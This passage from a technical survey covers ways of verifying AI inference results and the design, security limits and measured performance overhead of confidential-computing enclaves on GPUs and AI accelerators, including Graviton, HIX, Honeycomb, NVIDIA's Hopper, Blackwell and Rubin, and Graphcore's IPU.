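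Anyone who compares floating-point results therefore has to decide how much difference to accept. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each operation, either a theoretical bound or a measured threshold. For a sum of n products, the worst-case rounding error is about n × u times the sum of the products' absolute sizes, where u is the largest relative error from one rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the limit for 4,096 products is about 0.024% of the sum of their absolute sizes. Rounding errors typically cancel in part and grow with the square root of n, which would make them about 64 times smaller in this case. A measured threshold can therefore be much tighter, but an honest provider with an unusual chip might exceed it. Honest results always pass the theoretical bound, but it leaves a dishonest provider more room to alter results.

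### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (2025) uses such tolerances to check language models with very little extra computation by the provider. While the model runs, the provider encodes the largest of the model's internal values (activations) in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it, and tests whether the resulting values are close enough to the recorded ones. In the published tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even across different GPUs.

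Those results cover only the changes the researchers tried, and a provider could cheat in other ways. For example, it could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run the text once through the advertised model to get the fingerprint. The fingerprint would be genuine because it depends on how the advertised model processes the text, not on which model wrote it.

*DiFR* makes this harder by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed to choose tokens. The advertised model should then make nearly the same choices each time, so tokens it would be very unlikely to pick with that seed count as evidence of cheating. *DiFR* also has its own activation fingerprints, which could detect a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from as few as two tokens.

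All of these methods require the checker to have the weights, so they suit open models or an auditor with special access. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a compromise in which the server commits to all its internal values and then reveals those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.4 milliseconds, compared with minutes to create a zkLLM proof. However, one path covers only a small part of the computation, and the server has to reveal the weights along it.

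In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to combine tolerances with zero-knowledge proofs so that providers could keep their ordinary floating-point software. Song reports no false alarms in about 3.8 million calibration checks on five models. The system is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

### What the server can still read

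The "zero knowledge" in these proofs protects the provider from the customer, but the server that creates the proof still handles the prompt, the weights and every intermediate value in readable form. As with Slalom, this rules out running a secret model on a rented server. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights to the customer. Infobae reports that the time FlashProve takes to create a proof could also leak information about the weights.

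Homomorphic encryption hides the data from the server, but it doesn't by itself prove the answer is right. Ghodsi and colleagues compared SafetyNets with an early encrypted system, CryptoNets, on batches of 4,096 handwritten digits. The client needed about 600 seconds with CryptoNets, mostly for encryption, and less than 10 with SafetyNets. A GPU needs a protected place to decrypt a prompt if it is to keep the prompt secret while running at close to its normal speed.

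## Graviton: a research design for enclaves on GPUs

In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) designed a GPU that supports enclaves. They did not build the chip for the paper, but tested the design on an ordinary graphics card and emulated the missing hardware in software.

### Why the driver is a problem

Programs use a GPU through a driver, which is normally part of the host's operating system. The driver allocates the GPU's memory and writes the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. It also sets up the queues, called channels, that carry commands to the GPU. Each user normally has a separate address space and can't reach anyone else's data, but this separation depends on the driver, which the host controls.

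Suppose a hospital runs its software in a CPU enclave and sends encrypted scans to an ordinary GPU. Once the GPU has decrypted them, a malicious driver can add the page holding the scans to another user's page table and read them with its own program. The driver can also read GPU memory directly over the bus, or change a command so that the GPU runs a different program. The CPU enclave can't prevent this because it happens on another device.

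Moving the whole driver into the enclave would add a lot of code to the trusted computing base. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in *Honeycomb* that the driver for one AMD graphics card has about two million lines. While studying how the driver starts the card, they found five security bugs, all of which its developers confirmed and fixed.

### Taking the page tables away from the driver

Graviton leaves the driver outside the trusted computing base and moves the security checks to the GPU's command processor, the part of the chip that receives commands and passes them to the computing cores. The driver still controls where data goes in GPU memory, but it can change the page tables only through the command processor, which keeps a table of who owns each 4 KB page of protected memory.

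If the driver tries to map one of the hospital's pages into another user's address space, the command processor detects that the page has an owner and blocks the mapping. To take a page away from the hospital, the driver needs an authentication code that only the hospital's software can produce. If that software has crashed, the driver can still make the GPU close the whole channel, but the GPU wipes the pages first. A hostile host can therefore interrupt the work but not read the data.

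This table resembles the ownership table in AMD's SEV-SNP. At eight bytes per page, it takes up 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory, or about 0.2%. The table and the channel keys sit in a hidden region that neither the host nor ordinary GPU programs can reach. The GPU also blocks the host from reading the protected region over the bus.

### Keys, commands and copies

Each Graviton GPU would store a root key in fuses, as Intel's processors do, and use it to sign a new attestation key each time it starts. A certificate authority would then certify the new key.

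To open a protected channel, the customer's software sends the GPU a public key. The command processor creates a secret key for the channel and encrypts it with that public key, so the host can't read it. It signs a statement that includes the encrypted channel key, a hash of the public key, the firmware version and whether debugging is on. The customer's software checks the signature and decrypts the channel key. It uses this key and a counter to encrypt every later command, so the host can't forge, drop, repeat or reorder commands without detection.

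The customer's software encrypts data inside the CPU enclave, and the GPU copies the encrypted data into protected memory. A small program on the GPU's own cores then checks and decrypts it. This program has to arrive unencrypted, so the customer's software has the GPU measure the memory that holds it and sends secrets only if the measurement matches the expected value. Because the decryption is in software, developers can change the encryption method without a new chip.

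Most programmers would only need to link their code to Graviton's version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface for GPUs. Graviton leaves the GPU's computing cores and memory controller unchanged.

### What the customer has to trust

Graviton assumes an attacker who controls all the host's software and can tap both the CPU's memory bus and PCIe, the bus that connects the CPU to the GPU. The customer must trust the GPU, its firmware and its maker. The original paper puts the customer's program and the CUDA library in a CPU enclave, unless they run on the customer's own premises, and leaves removing this requirement to future work. This contradicts Wang and Oswald (2024), who write in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a survey of GPU enclave designs, that Graviton avoids the need for a CPU enclave.

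The customer also has to trust the GPU's memory, which Graviton doesn't encrypt. Volos and colleagues argue that encryption and an integrity tree would use too much of the memory's capacity and bandwidth. They rely instead on the fact that server GPUs have stacks of memory in the same package as the cores, where the connections are extremely difficult to tap. They exclude attacks in which whoever assembles the package hides a malicious layer between the memory and the GPU.

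This argument doesn't cover every GPU, because many graphics cards, including the ones in Graviton's tests, have separate memory chips on the circuit board, where they are much easier to reach.

### What ran on a real GPU

Volos and colleagues tested Graviton on an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black with open-source drivers. Real hardware performed the workloads' computation and encrypted and decrypted the data. Nobody can reprogram the command processor in an existing GPU, so each new command interrupted the CPU, which carried it out in software. The customer's program and the CUDA library ran as ordinary software, not in an SGX enclave.

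| Workload | Overhead against the same GPU without protection |
|---|---|
| Training and testing an 11-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures | 17% |
| Training and testing a network that compresses and rebuilds handwritten digits (MNIST) | 33% |
| Calculating option prices (BlackScholes) | 26% |

Volos and colleagues got the 17% slowdown for CIFAR-10 by simulating a hardware decryption circuit that the GPU didn't have. Decrypting each launch command in software took about 3 microseconds, and they replaced this step with a delay of about 0.03 microseconds, based on published timings for such a circuit. With software decryption, the slowdown was 73% during start-up, 57% during testing and 53% during training, because the classifier launches many short GPU programs. The MNIST figure appears in the same chart and is probably based on the same simulated circuit. The BlackScholes result depends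 much less on the circuit because BlackScholes runs one long GPU program for each batch.

These estimates could be too high or too low. A real command processor would handle page-table requests faster than the emulation, which sends every step over the bus. But the estimates also exclude the overhead of the CPU enclave, which could be large on the SGX processors of the time.

Copying was the slowest part. Moving 64 MB to the GPU took 177 milliseconds, compared with 11 without protection. At those rates, loading a language model with 7 billion weights (14 GB) would take about 37 seconds instead of 2.3. The delay would matter little for a service that loads its model once and keeps it on the GPU, but it would greatly slow a system that constantly moves data between the CPU and the GPU. Graviton also covers only one GPU, and Volos and colleagues left secure communication between several GPUs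 to future work.

They also hoped to find out whether the design would suit other accelerators, and Vaswani later worked on an enclave for Graphcore's IPU.

### HIX: changing the CPU instead

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, which is designed to work with unmodified GPUs. HIX moves the parts of the driver that control the GPU into a separate SGX enclave and changes the CPU so that only this enclave can reach the addresses that control the GPU. Whenever the CPU loads a translation for one of these addresses, it checks which enclave requested it and compares the translation with a protected record.

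The host could also try to redirect the traffic by reconfiguring the PCIe bus. HIX changes the controller that connects the CPU to the bus so that it rejects any change to the GPU's addresses or route once the driver's enclave has started. If the host kills that enclave, the GPU stays locked until someone shuts down and restarts the machine, which clears the GPU's memory.

The same method could protect other accelerators on the bus without changing them, but it gives less protection against physical attacks. HIX encrypts the data it copies to the GPU, but an ordinary GPU can't check who sent a command. An attacker who attaches hardware to the PCIe bus could inject commands, and one with physical access to the GPU's memory could read the unencrypted data there. Jang and colleagues exclude both attacks from their threat model.

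The HIX prototype emulated the changes to the CPU and the bus in virtual-machine software and used a real NVIDIA GTX 580. Nine standard GPU programs took 26.8% longer on average than without protection. Three short programs finished sooner with HIX because it started up faster, and without them the average rises to about 59%. The program closest to training a neural network took 81.5% longer. Large matrix multiplications, which involve much more computation for each byte copied, took only about 6% longer.

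### Honeycomb: checking GPU programs before they run

Changes to a chip take years to reach data centres, so other researchers have tried to build GPU enclaves from existing parts. *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, by Wu, Tian and Kim, proposes using CPU enclaves such as SGX. Honeycomb, which Mai and colleagues built for an AMD RX6900XT graphics card, uses AMD's confidential virtual machines and inspects every GPU program before it runs.

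The inspection tries to prove that a program can access only the memory it is allowed to use. Take a program that fills a block of memory, with 128 groups of 256 threads each writing one four-byte number. Thread t in group g writes to the address

base + 4 × (256g + t).

The largest values of g and t are 127 and 255, so the last number starts 131,068 bytes after the base address and ends at 131,072. Honeycomb can prove this from the program's machine code without running it. When the customer launches the program, Honeycomb only has to check that the base address leaves room for those 131,072 bytes.

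Neural networks suit this approach because they mostly access memory in regular patterns. Honeycomb needed no extra checks during execution for ResNet18 or the language model BERT. If a program reads an address from memory and then uses it, the inspection can't determine that address in advance, so the developer has to add a check that runs with the program.

The driver runs in a separate virtual machine. A small monitor underneath intercepts everything the driver sends to the GPU and keeps an ownership table like Graviton's. A second monitor, inside the customer's virtual machine, allows only inspected programs to run. Mai and colleagues report that the trusted computing base is 18 times smaller than a Linux-based system's, and that BERT and a small GPT model ran about 2% slower.

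Honeycomb needs no new circuits in the GPU, but it needs a trusted path to it, which requires either a secure bus or a server that detects physical tampering. Customers also have to know how the server's hardware is connected. Mai and colleagues trust the GPU's memory for the same reason as Graviton's designers, although the RX6900XT has its memory chips on the circuit board. In their prototype, they had not yet switched on AMD's protection for the virtual machine that held the driver.

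### Trade-offs between the designs

| Design | New hardware | Where the driver runs | Protection against attacks on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | GPU command processor and bus interface | Host's operating system | Yes |
| HIX | CPU and PCIe controller | SGX enclave | Data copies only |
| Honeycomb | None in the GPU | Separate virtual machine under a monitor | Requires a secure bus or tamper detection |

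The overheads don't show which design is fastest, because the researchers used different GPUs, programs and emulation methods. The more practical difference is who would have to implement each design. Graviton requires a GPU maker to change its chips, and NVIDIA later built an enclave into its H100. HIX requires changes from a CPU maker, while a cloud company could adopt much of Honeycomb by itself. Wang and Oswald also describe HETEE, which adds a separate security controller to a rack of servers and leaves the CPU and GPU unchanged.

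Encrypting GPU memory would reduce the need to trust how the memory is physically built, but only two of the ten research designs in Wang and Oswald's comparison encrypt it. One of them, LITE, keeps data encrypted in both the GPU's memory and its caches, and decrypts it in software just before use.

Graviton, HIX and Honeycomb all leave side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or patterns of activity, out of their threat models. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) criticised GPU enclave proposals for this. According to Wang and Oswald, it showed that an attacker could classify pictures accurately just by timing the GPU programs that processed them. Encrypting Graviton's commands doesn't prevent this, because the host can still see when the software sends them.

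Other attacks in the survey target the model. In one, researchers measured the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable and identified the structure of neural networks with up to 96.8% accuracy. The host can also interfere with the computation, because Graviton and HIX let untrusted software control the GPU's voltage and clock speed. On an ordinary GPU, researchers used timed changes to these settings to cause errors that reduced image classifiers' accuracy by an average of 69.1%. Wang and Oswald expect similar attacks to work against GPU enclaves but did not test this because few such enclaves were commercially available.

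## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA built its first GPU enclave from a feature that protected films. Its GPUs could set aside an area of memory for decrypted video, and any part of the chip that read from this area could not write outside it. Only a secured display engine could send the video out, to a screen. A few NVIDIA engineers wondered whether a similar barrier could protect computation. For the Ampere generation of GPUs, they designed firmware that let only one small security processor move data out of the protected area, and made it encrypt the data first.

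This trial version, called Ampere Protected Memory, kept the customer's data confidential but not their code, and it protected the integrity of neither. A hostile host couldn't read a hospital's scans, but it could alter the program that analysed them and cause wrong diagnoses. Microsoft offered it on its Azure cloud as a private preview. The H100, the main data-centre GPU of the next generation, Hopper, was already late in development when the engineers asked for the circuits needed for full protection. NVIDIA opened early access to the H100's enclave in July 2023 and later made it generally available, at first only to customers using a single GPU.

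### How the H100 protects a computation

The H100 can't form an enclave by itself. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse its scans this way. The cloud operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it, which wipes its memory and registers. As the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. It also blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region covering most of the GPU's memory.

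NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the hospital's virtual machine, then agrees on a master secret with the GPU, and both derive the same set of keys from it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) identified 44 such keys on the H100, 32 of which belong to the eight copy engines that move data in and out of the GPU. Each engine has four keys, with one per direction for applications and one per direction for the driver.

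The GPU also sends the virtual machine a signed attestation report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration. A verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked its certificate, and that the measurements match the values NVIDIA has published. The verifier can run inside the virtual machine or as an online service. If these checks pass, the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready and programs can start using it. The report also shows whether the GPU is in a debugging mode that allows performance monitoring, so the hospital can refuse to use it in that mode.

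The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts each scan with one of the shared keys and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted scan, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the check fails if the host resends an old message. Results return the same way.

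Once the data is inside the protected region, the GPU's cores process it unencrypted. The GPU blocks programs running on those cores from accessing memory outside the region. Only engines that encrypt their output can move data out.

NVIDIA puts the driver inside the confidential virtual machine, whereas Graviton left it on the host and had the GPU check the driver's changes to the page tables. NVIDIA's design requires the customer to trust the driver and the guest operating system, but it lets existing GPU programs run without being rewritten.

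### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Published descriptions disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that data and weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes that memory as unencrypted on both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell.

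NVIDIA's own engineers confirm Verma and Drean's account, at least for the H100. The H100 isolates the protected region of memory from the host but does not encrypt it. The engineers consider it safe from common physical attack tools, such as interposers, because the memory sits in the same package as the processor. Graviton's designers made the same assumption. An attacker who opened the package and probed the connections might be able to read the data, but the H100's threat model excludes this attack. Because the memory is not encrypted, the cores can read weights from it as fast as they would without protection.

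### Inspecting closed firmware

NVIDIA has published the source code for part of its driver, but not for the GPU's firmware or the part of CUDA that launches programs. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the H100 by modifying the published code and recording what passed between the software and the GPU. They identified six routes for data and found some unprotected information on most of them.

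On the route that carries management commands, the GPU and the driver encrypt the commands but leave most of the accompanying information readable, so the host can follow the progress of each request. It can also change the markers that show where the next command begins, which might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands. On a second route, large transfers take noticeably longer than small ones, so their timing can reveal their size. The commands that wipe GPU memory are signed, but the host can read them and tamper with the signal that reports when the wiping is finished.

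Gu and colleagues also tried to read every position in the GPU's 16 MB control area as the host would. About 333,000 of the 4.2 million positions returned a value other than zero or an error with protection off, compared with 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA does not document what most of those positions do.

These gaps did not let Gu and colleagues extract a customer's data or a model's weights. However, they could only suggest how CUDA probably protects its transfers, because the relevant code is closed. These transfers are the most important route for machine learning because they carry the weights, the input data and the GPU programs. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

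Users still have to trust this firmware after attestation. NVIDIA writes it and publishes the measurements it has to match, so a match shows only that the GPU is running a version NVIDIA released.

The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU enclave. The confidential virtual machine holds the data before it reaches the GPU, holds the transfer keys and has full control over the GPU's configuration. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore read the hospital's scans without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues list a dozen published studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, and researchers have since forged attestations by attacking the CPU side.

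### Speed on a single H100

Chrapek and colleagues measured an overhead of 4% to 8% on an H100, but other tests have found larger losses. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, which is part of Mozilla, tested two language models on a Google Cloud machine with one H100. Protection reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B (from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second) and by 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B (from 994 to 820). They report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected speed instead of the unprotected speed.

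They also report that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. This increase is a poor guide to normal use, because the average wait was at least 280 seconds even without protection. The server received ten Mistral requests a second but could finish only about one and a half, so the test mainly measured how quickly a queue built up.

In a more useful test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress by starting a new one whenever another finished. Protection reduced throughput by about 10% to 17%. The protected Qwen model reached its maximum throughput with 32 requests in progress, while the unprotected one kept improving up to 40. A company that tested its service only under light traffic could therefore overestimate how many users a protected GPU can serve.

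Wang and colleagues did not measure where the overhead came from. They cite a 2024 benchmark of Hopper GPUs in which Zhu and colleagues identified data transfers between the CPU and the GPU as an important source of delay.

### A fixed cost for every command

Asad and Grunseid traced the delays in more detail on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so they have an interest in the results. They ran each test with and without protection on the same machine. The GPUs did arithmetic almost as fast with protection on, and nearly all the overhead came from communication.

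A GPU waits for the CPU to launch each small program it runs. A language model can need well over a hundred launches to produce one token for each request in a batch. Asad and Grunseid found that a launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Protection therefore adds about 12 microseconds to each launch, however much work the GPU then does.

As a hypothetical example, suppose protection adds 0.5 milliseconds to every step, roughly the extra time for 40 launches. A step that normally takes 5 milliseconds becomes 10% longer. If the server handles a larger batch and a step takes 50 milliseconds, the same 0.5 milliseconds makes it only 1% longer.

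Developers can also reduce the number of launches by having CUDA record a sequence of them as a "graph" and replay it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model and makes 181 launches per step. Without a graph, protection lengthened a step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. With the whole step recorded as one graph, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Ordinary inference software records the step in pieces, so its slowdown falls between these two. When Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 9 billion weights in vLLM, protection cut the speed by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second.

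### Why standard software is slower

Larger batches don't remove every delay. After each step, the CPU needs a copy of the new tokens. Normally it requests the copy and prepares the next step while the copy is under way. With protection on, the data has to pass through the bounce buffer, and the request can block the CPU until the copy is complete. The GPU then sits idle until it receives its next command.

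Asad and Grunseid measured this with Qwen3-8B in SGLang, another popular inference program. Protection reduced throughput by 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and by 39% with 64. At 64 requests, the GPU also drew less power, 543 watts instead of 687, because it was idle more of the time. Throughput fell by more than power did, so each token took about 29% more energy by the researchers' own figures, although they conclude that protection doesn't increase energy use.

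The solution is to run the copy in a separate thread so that the main program can continue. On a single GPU, this reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. With this and other changes, Qwen2.5-72B lost at most 0.6% of its speed in tests with up to 32 requests, although the loss reached 6.5% with long prompts and replies. The improvement from almost 40% to under 1% is partly due to the change of model. A model with 72 billion weights takes longer for each step than one with 8 billion, so a fixed delay slows it by a smaller percentage.

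Some of the delay is a side effect of security features. NVIDIA disables certain timers in confidential mode because an attacker could use precise timings to infer what a program is doing. Inference software uses these timers to choose the fastest version of each GPU program, and without them it may choose a slow one. Developers have had to switch to a different clock.

Asad and Grunseid measured their headline overhead of 1% to 3% with tuned software and long replies. They ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token replies. The overhead was 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. When they shortened the replies to 256 tokens, the eight-GPU overhead rose to 14.4%. The headline figure is therefore reasonable for a service that writes long answers, but too low for one that sorts messages or answers yes-or-no questions.

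Two other companies have published results for Blackwell. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, which sells access to models running in enclaves, found that protection added about 1% to the time per token with NVIDIA's tuned inference program. With vLLM, which NVIDIA had not tuned for confidential mode, it added around 30% on a busy server and more than 100% on a lightly used one. NVIDIA promises 98% of normal performance in the headline of *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, but only two of the 14 throughput results in the accompanying table reach that level, and the average loss was about 3.9%.

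| Source | GPUs | Model and software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, tuned SGLang | Usually about 1%, at most 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang, long replies | About 3% |
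| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang, short replies | 14.4% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |

All three sets of Blackwell results come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. They agree that tuned software usually loses only a few per cent of its speed, but Verma and Drean, as well as Asad and Grunseid, published much worse figures for standard software. The results from Anonym have no commercial connection to NVIDIA, but cover only one H100. NVIDIA promises that customers can move existing programs into the enclave without changing them. The programs run unchanged, but getting close to normal speed can require changes to the inference software.

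### Loading data onto the GPU

Encryption also slows bulk transfers. On Verma and Drean's B300 server, the fastest route from the CPU to the GPU normally carried 55.7 GB a second, but only 4 to 11 with protection on. A normally slower route fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB a second, so developers who follow the standard advice on fast transfers will choose the slower route when protection is on. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB a second on the B200. They found that using more CPU threads didn't help, because only about one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB a second.

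At 10 GB a second, loading the 140 GB of weights in the largest Llama 2 model takes 14 seconds, compared with less than three at the normal speed. As with Graviton, the delay hardly matters unless a service keeps moving data, for example by switching between models.

A newer standard, TDISP, could remove the need for the bounce buffer by letting a trusted GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly, while the hardware encrypts the connection. Both the CPU and the GPU must support it. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for a recent NVIDIA driver say that Hopper and Blackwell still use bounce buffers, and Linux gained its first support for the necessary encryption only in February 2026.

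### Traffic between GPUs

A model that is too large for one GPU must run on several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. On Hopper, NVIDIA encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA calls this arrangement Protected PCIe and supports it on servers with eight GPUs. An attacker who could tap NVLink might be able to read or alter the data on it. Blackwell encrypts NVLink as well.

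This adds a second slowdown, which grows with the amount of data the GPUs exchange. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed large transfers between B200s by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. They also list a 10% loss for all-reduce, the operation in which GPUs add up their partial results, but the speeds they give (156 GB a second with encryption and 185 without) work out to a 16% loss.

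Larger batches don't necessarily reduce the percentage slowdown from encryption, because they also produce more data to exchange. If the GPUs spend 20% of each step exchanging data and encryption makes the exchanges take 12% longer, the whole step takes 2.4% longer. Doubling both the arithmetic and the traffic leaves that percentage the same.

The amount of traffic depends on how developers divide the model. In tensor parallelism, every GPU calculates part of each layer, and the GPUs have to combine their results before the next layer can start. When MiniMax-M2.7 was partly divided this way and gave 256-token replies, the overhead grew from 9.0% for prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for prompts of 32,000. Asad and Grunseid also tested a 397-billion-weight Qwen model without dividing its attention layers, and its overhead fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The two tests used different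 models and numbers of GPUs, so they don't show exactly how much of the difference in overhead came from how the models were divided. Using tensor parallelism over fewer GPUs can also reduce overhead. MiniMax-M2.7 had half as much overhead on four GPUs as on eight, and still ran at 94% of the eight-GPU speed.

How much of this overhead comes from encryption is less clear. Verma and Drean found that protection added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell. It added almost as much on Hopper, 9 to 13 microseconds, even though NVLink is unencrypted there. They attribute the delay to preparatory work by the GPU's firmware, but can't confirm this because the firmware is closed. If a model made 100 such exchanges per token on Blackwell and the GPUs had nothing else to do while they waited, the delay would add 1 to 1.5 milliseconds per token, regardless of how much data they sent.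 For large transfers, Blackwell kept 89% of its normal speed and Hopper 94%, so encryption may explain only part of that loss too.

Launching programs also takes longer when several Blackwell GPUs work together. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch in an eight-GPU group, roughly twice the time on a single protected GPU. Verma and Drean saw a similar doubling on Blackwell but none on Hopper, and had no explanation for it.

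### Training on several GPUs

Training incurs both overheads, because GPUs have to combine their updates as well as their intermediate results. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their company's models on eight B200s. For a model with 41 billion weights, protection increased the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. For a model of similar size that uses only some of its weights for each token, the increase was 11%.

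The 41-billion-weight model's overhead rose to 24% when it used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The unprotected step also got longer, to 14.5 seconds, which doesn't fit Asad and Grunseid's explanation that faster arithmetic shortens the step and leaves communication as a larger share of it.

Verma and Drean found larger losses when they trained existing models further on eight GPUs. They ran each configuration once with protection and once without.

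| Model | GPUs | Training method | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | Eight H200s (Hopper) | All weights | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | Eight H200s (Hopper) | LoRA | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | Eight B300s (Blackwell) | All weights | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | Eight B300s (Blackwell) | LoRA | 29.7% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This takes less arithmetic, but the CPU still has to send many of the same commands, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step. Companies often choose LoRA to adapt a model cheaply to their own data, and they would lose part of that saving inside an enclave.

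Even with these losses, GPU enclaves make much larger training runs possible than CPU enclaves do. Training the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 would take about 266 years on one CPU server. A server with eight B200s would take about six years if each GPU sustained the 550 trillion operations a second that Asad and Grunseid report for their protected 16-bit run. Around two dozen such servers could finish in three months.

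Those servers would have to exchange data over a network, and neither team measured that. Asad and Grunseid explain that a network card normally reads and writes GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA blocks this in confidential mode. The data instead has to pass through the CPU at both ends, using the same slow encrypted channel as other transfers. Training a frontier model on thousands of GPUs could therefore have a much higher overhead than the 10% to 32% measured inside one server.

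### Vera Rubin: one enclave for a whole rack

NVIDIA's next generation is meant to reduce this problem by protecting more GPUs as a single system. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack and encrypts every connection between them. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Blackwell's protection covers at most eight GPUs linked by NVLink, so a model or training run on Rubin could use nine times as many GPUs before it had to leave the protected connections.

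The rack also uses NVIDIA's own CPU, Vera. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports NVIDIA's claim that Vera's confidential computing feature makes the rack-scale enclave possible. A customer would have to trust NVIDIA for both the CPU and the GPU, instead of depending on Intel's or AMD's enclave.

NVIDIA says the system is in full production, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models". The benchmarks by Wang, Asad, Verma and their colleagues don't test that promise, because they all used Hopper or Blackwell. The published specifications give some reason for caution. According to VentureBeat's comparison, each Rubin GPU can do 2.5 times as much low-precision arithmetic as a Blackwell GPU, but its NVLink connection is only twice as fast. If protection added the same delay to each command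 and slowed NVLink by the same proportion as on Blackwell, the overhead would take up a larger share of each step on Rubin, because the steps are shorter.

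## Enclaves on chips designed for machine learning: Graphcore's IPU and Google's TPU

By May 2020, Microsoft and Graphcore had a development board with an enclave for Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an accelerator intended only for AI. A month earlier, Brundage and colleagues had written that nobody had demonstrated an enclave on hardware designed for machine learning. The two companies published their design in 2022. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, where they call the enclave IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX).

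### A chip that follows a fixed schedule

An IPU has 1,472 small cores, called tiles, each with its own memory on the chip, for a total of about 900 MB. Reading this memory always takes the same time, so the IPU doesn't need caches or speculation (starting work before knowing whether it is necessary). Both features have leaked secrets from ordinary processors.

Before an IPU program starts, a compiler decides which tile does each part of the calculation and when the tiles exchange data. The program therefore contains its whole schedule, and the host mostly has to place data where the tiles will read it. A GPU waits for the host to launch each small program, which is why Graviton authenticates every command and NVIDIA's customers have to trust the driver.

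### One training job, step by step

Suppose two hospitals want a developer to train a model on their scans, on a rented server that none of them trusts. The developer compiles the model on its own computer and encrypts the resulting program. The compiler also produces a manifest listing the details needed to run the job. Each hospital encrypts its scans with its own key, and everyone uploads their files to the server.

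A security chip on the IPU's board is the root of trust. It switches the IPU into a trusted mode that blocks the host from the tiles' memory and the chip's settings. It then wipes the memory, measures the settings and signs an attestation report, which also covers the manifest and the identities of everyone taking part. If the hospitals accept the report, they send their encrypted keys to the security chip and can then disconnect.

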